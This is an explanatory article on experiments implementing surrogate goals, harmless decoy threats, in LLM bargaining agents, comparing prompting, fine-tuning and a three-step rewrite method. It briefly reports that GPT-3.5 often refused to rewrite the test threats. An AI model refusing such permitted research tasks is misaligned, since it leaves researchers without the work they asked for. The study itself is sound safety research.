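*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* also describes the first experiments with surrogate goals in language models. Surrogate goals are harmless decoys for threats, and in these experiments the goal was to prevent the threatener from burning its own money.

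Oesterheld and four colleagues used 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 drafted and they corrected. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to pay for a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spend a certain amount spreading damaging rumors about the restaurant, while the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on pineapple pizzas.

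The decoy can fail if the agent responds differently to the two threats. Suppose it gives in to threats to spread rumors 60 percent of the time but to threats to burn money only 30 percent of the time. A threatener who would spend the same amount on either is more likely to succeed by threatening to spread rumors, so it does that and the restaurant is no safer.

The researchers had to change how the models responded to threats before they could test whether the responses matched. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in, while others gave in to pointless threats, sometimes as often as to real ones. The researchers wrote instructions that made the responses more varied and told the models to ignore pointless threats. A language model's response to a newcomer's threat might therefore depend more on its instructions than on how believable the threat is.

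The researchers then compared four methods:

- They described the surrogate goal in the prompt and asked the model to adopt it.
- They trained the model further on examples of the right responses, which developers call fine-tuning.
- They split the task into three separate conversations. In the first, the model decided whether the message contained a surrogate threat. In the second, it rewrote any such threat as the ordinary one. In the third, it answered the rewritten version.
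- They used the same three steps, with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The third conversation contains no mention of burned money. A model that saw the original threat might refuse, reasoning that its user had nothing to lose.

Fine-tuning matched the responses to ordinary threats most closely, the three-step method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. The researchers tested for these with 1,216 situations in which money might burn for reasons other than a threat, such as an artist setting fire to banknotes in protest. An agent that tried to stop such protests would be a nuisance to its owner. The three-step method changed what the models did in these situations by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning.

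The researchers tested older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats, which left usable three-step answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The models could only give in or refuse. A real agent could also call the police or make a counteroffer, and it would be harder to match those actions to responses to burned money.

The experiments included no threatener, so they did not test whether one would switch to threatening to burn money. An agent that responds the same way to that threat and to an ordinary one gives the threatener no reason to prefer the harmless threat. The owner could make the agent slightly less likely to give in to ordinary threats, but a threatener unaware of the surrogate goal would then carry out its harmful threat more often.

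The threatener also has to believe that the agent cares about the surrogate goal, and a new agent has no record of giving in to such threats. The three-step method might help. Outsiders could read the short program that passes a message through the three steps and send the program test messages, even though they can't read the model. They would still have to trust that the agent's owner was using that program.
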